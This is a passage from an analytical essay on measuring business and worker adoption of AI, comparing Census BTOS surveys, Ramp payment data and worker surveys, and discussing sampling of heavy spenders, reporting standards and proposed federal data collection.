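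BTOS already appears every two weeks, so Ramp's monthly data add little to estimates of the national rate. Benchmarking is more useful for figures that official surveys collect rarely. For example, the AI supplement put the employment-weighted rate at 32% in the winter of 2025–26, when the firm-weighted rate was 18%. If the log-odds of the employment-weighted rate have since changed by as much as those of the regular BTOS rate, it would be about 41% in September 2026. That matches the rough estimate made earlier from adoption rates by firm size. The next supplement could be used to check both estimates.

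### Why the method breaks near 100%

Benchmarking stops working when nearly every firm in the fast series uses AI. Suppose the official rate is 60% and the fast series rises from 95% to 97%. The log-odds rule predicts an official rate of 72%, but it would predict 79% if the fast series had risen to 98%. A one-point error in the fast series, which a few misread receipts could cause, would therefore move the national estimate by more than seven points. If the fast series then stayed at 98%, the rule would predict no further growth, even if millions of firms outside the series were still adopting AI.

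The official rate will eventually become less informative too. Once 95% of firms use AI, the rate will be the same whether most workers use it all day or a few people at each firm use it once a week. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives this as the reason for shifting from adoption to spending per employee, saying that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That was premature, since Ramp's own rate was still only 55.9% in September, though it was already 80% in the information sector.

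### Measuring a few very heavy users

Spending on AI is very uneven. In Ramp's data for June 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $11.38 per employee per month. The median was $611 among the top 10% of these firms and $7,449 among the top 1%. Kharazian reports that these medians had risen to $16.32, $801 and about $10,200 by October, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

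When spending is this concentrated, a survey can estimate adoption accurately but still be far off on total spending. Suppose 100,000 firms pay for AI and 1,000 of them account for 80% of the money. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of these heavy spenders on average, but could easily contain 11 or 29 by chance. The estimated total would be about 36% too low with 11 and 36% too high with 29. The same sample would estimate a share of firms near 50% with a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points.

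A better design would include all 1,000 heavy spenders and draw the other 1,000 firms at random from the remaining 99,000. Each heavy spender would represent only itself, and each randomly drawn firm would represent 99 firms. Sampling error would affect only the 20% of spending that comes from lighter users, so a 10% error in that part would change the total by 2%.

Heavy spenders are hard to find in advance because a firm's number of employees is a poor guide to its AI spending. A start-up with 20 employees that spends $10,200 a month per employee spends $204,000 a month in total, while a retailer with 100,000 employees that spends $16.32 per employee spends $1.6 million. The agency would need to include both kinds of firm, because the start-up matters for measuring intensity and the retailer for measuring total spending. It could identify them from the previous year's answers about AI expenses,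 or from AI companies' customer lists if it could obtain them.

Reports of total spending should also show how that spending is distributed. If the top 1% of spenders doubled their spending and everyone else's stayed flat, the total in the example would rise by 80% while the median stayed the same. Publishing the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top 1%'s share of spending would show whether growth was this concentrated. Most of the money may still come from one department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

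Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because prices change quickly. AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In the four weeks to October 23, token spending among Ramp customers using its tracking product rose by 8.9%, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1%. A spending index alone would have missed most of the growth in tokens. But token counts are imperfect too, because a programmer's AI agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a clerk's chatbot uses in a year.

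Questions about people are easier to interpret. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers whether firms use AI, how often they use it, how much they spend on it and what percentage of their staff use it. Similar questions in BTOS would distinguish a firm where one person uses AI from a firm where everyone does.

### Worker surveys as a separate check

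Worker surveys don't depend on what a manager knows or what a company buys, so they can expose errors that business surveys and payment records share. Two American surveys at first seem to disagree. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that in March 2026, 55% had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks.

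Two differences in the Census question should raise the Census figure. The question covers all AI, including machine learning and voice recognition, and its list of tasks may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The samples also differ, since the Real-Time Population Survey recruits people online and is designed to be nationally representative, while the Census Bureau selects households from its own address list.

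Both surveys also asked about the previous week, which allows a closer comparison. The Census Bureau reports the answers as percentages of AI users, so the table shows them multiplied by 55% to give shares of all workers.

| Share of workers | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Census Bureau, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use for work | 41% | 55% |
| At least once last week | 35% | 38.5% |
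| Every day last week | 12% | 13% |

The gap shrinks from 14 points to about three for weekly use and one for daily use, so most of the disagreement concerns occasional users. Weekly use in the Real-Time Population Survey had been growing by about nine points a year, and four months of that growth could account for the three-point gap in weekly use.

Other worker surveys give lower levels but also show growth, so the rise in adoption is much more certain than the level. Goldschlag reports that AI use at work rose from 16% to 21% in Pew's polls between 2024 and 2025, and from 12% to 19% in Gallup's. A survey by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found a rise from 30% to 36% in the year to December 2025.

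Worker surveys can also test the official business figures. The share of workers who use AI can't exceed the share employed at firms where someone uses it. In the winter supplement to BTOS, firms whose workers used AI for tasks accounted for 41% of employment. If 35% of all workers used AI weekly, about 86% of the staff at those firms would have to be weekly users, which is hard to believe. If firms using AI instead accounted for 78% of employment, as in the executive survey, 45% of their staff would have to be weekly users.

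This comparison isn't exact, because worker surveys include government employees and the self-employed, whom BTOS leaves out. Workers may also use AI without telling their employer, or overstate their use. Still, the comparison suggests that BTOS misses a good deal of informal use. BTOS remains a reasonable source for the share of firms that say they use AI in their business, but its employment-weighted rate probably understates the share of workers at firms where workers use AI.

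### What a published rate should include

Many disputes over AI adoption would be easier to settle if every published rate came with the same basic facts. The table lists a minimum standard and shows how it applies to the two main American series.

| Item | BTOS | Ramp AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Nonfarm businesses with employees | Ramp's business customers |
| Unit and definition | Firm that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Business that paid for AI during the month |
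| Firm-weighted rate | 18% in winter 2025–26 | No national estimate |
| Employment-weighted rate | 32% in winter 2025–26 | No national estimate |
| Response or coverage | About 10% of invited firms | About 1.4% of employers, self-selected |
| Breaks | New wording in November 2025 and October 2026 | New methods in August 2025 and 2026 |
| Effect of reweighting | Size weights lower the rate by about half a point | Size weights would lower 55.9% to no less than 50.0% |

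The last row is especially useful for commercial data. If weighting by size and sector moves an estimate by 15 points, the sample differs greatly from the economy, and readers should suspect that it also differs in ways the weights don't capture. A small change is less informative, because the weights may omit the characteristics that matter.

Publishers should also keep old vintages of their data available. The FRED Blog explains how to graph Ramp's series, but anyone checking a past forecast needs the figures as they stood when the forecaster made it, because later revisions can make a bad forecast look accurate.

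### Claims that current data can carry

The data are good enough for a legislator to say that about a quarter of American employers report using AI, that the share is rising, and that large firms are more likely to use it. Whether most workers use AI at work depends on the definition of use. The Census Bureau's figure is 55%, but the same survey implies that fewer than four in ten used it in a given week. A training program for regular users should start from the lower figure.

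*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note proposing public indicators to watch, concludes that the evidence does not yet show broad job displacement. Tabarrok also notes that in every sector except information, at least 92% of firms in the BTOS supplement reported no effect on employment. The Federal Reserve note finds no clear divergence in productivity growth between sectors with high and low AI exposure.

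These sources can support the claim that AI has not yet caused large job losses across the economy, but not a count of jobs lost to AI or a claim that no group of workers has been harmed. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen mainly because hiring slowed, so a policy that responds only to mass layoffs could miss this decline. Soto and colleagues recommend tracking job openings and young people's participation in the labor force as well as unemployment.

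Goldschlag warns that asking firms about AI's effects will become less useful over time. A bank that has just installed a chatbot may know whether it hired fewer clerks as a result, but ten years later, after reorganizing its branches and replacing its software, it won't know how many clerks it would have employed without AI. Agencies should therefore ask these questions now.

### Official plans

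Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the government still lacks detailed, timely and impartial data on how AI affects workers and firms. The most concrete improvement under way is a question about AI expenses in the 2025 wave of the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which should provide dollar amounts from a broad set of sectors. Only the survey's 2023 results were available by mid-2026, so with a similar delay the first AI figures may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

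That delay makes the new survey a good candidate for benchmarking. It could supply the level of AI spending for each sector, and card payments could show how spending has changed since the survey. Analysts would first have to make sure that both sources count the same purchases, such as AI features sold as part of a larger software contract.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs. The plan and two bills in Congress also propose a research hub to coordinate the work. Goldschlag makes more specific proposals, such as asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year and running BTOS supplements more often. He would also use tax returns or state unemployment insurance systems to add occupations to the government payroll records that cover nearly all employers. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations.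 With such records, researchers could follow young programmers across the whole economy, which neither ADP's data nor the existing public records allow.

Another proposal would add AI questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the monthly government survey of hiring and layoffs. A bipartisan group of senators has asked for counts of the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from AI. These counts would supply the job numbers missing from BTOS, but managers may find it hard to count the people their firm would have hired without AI.

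### Uses that the data still miss

Official figures on AI use largely leave out American businesses without employees, which far outnumber those with employees. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026) draws on a survey that includes them. Of its 13,608 respondents in 2024, about 8,500 answered an open-ended question about whether they used or planned to use AI, and for what. Their answers help show what a self-employed designer or bookkeeper does with AI, but they are a poor basis for an adoption rate because the question combines current use with plans and more than a third of respondents skipped it.

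AI inside other software is harder to measure because users may not know it is there. If an accounting program starts sorting receipts with AI, a shop owner who never bought an AI product may mistakenly report not using AI. Payment records show only the price of the whole program. Surveys could ask about specific functions, such as automatic sorting of receipts, and software companies could report how many customers use each AI feature. Either method would still require a decision about which features count as AI.

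There is little evidence from poorer countries, and global averages can hide this. Benaich describes a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey that covered 97 countries and found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organizations using AI regularly. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world economic output, so a country with an economy 1% the size of America's counted for 1% as much, even if it had just as many workers. In addition, more than a third of all respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

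The European survey analyzed in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) is a better model. Interviewers met in person with about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 35 countries, including several candidates for EU membership. In 2024, 12% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but the rate ranged from under 3% to about 25% across countries. In-person interviews could reach workers who would never join an online panel, and repeating the survey would show whether the countries with low rates were catching up.
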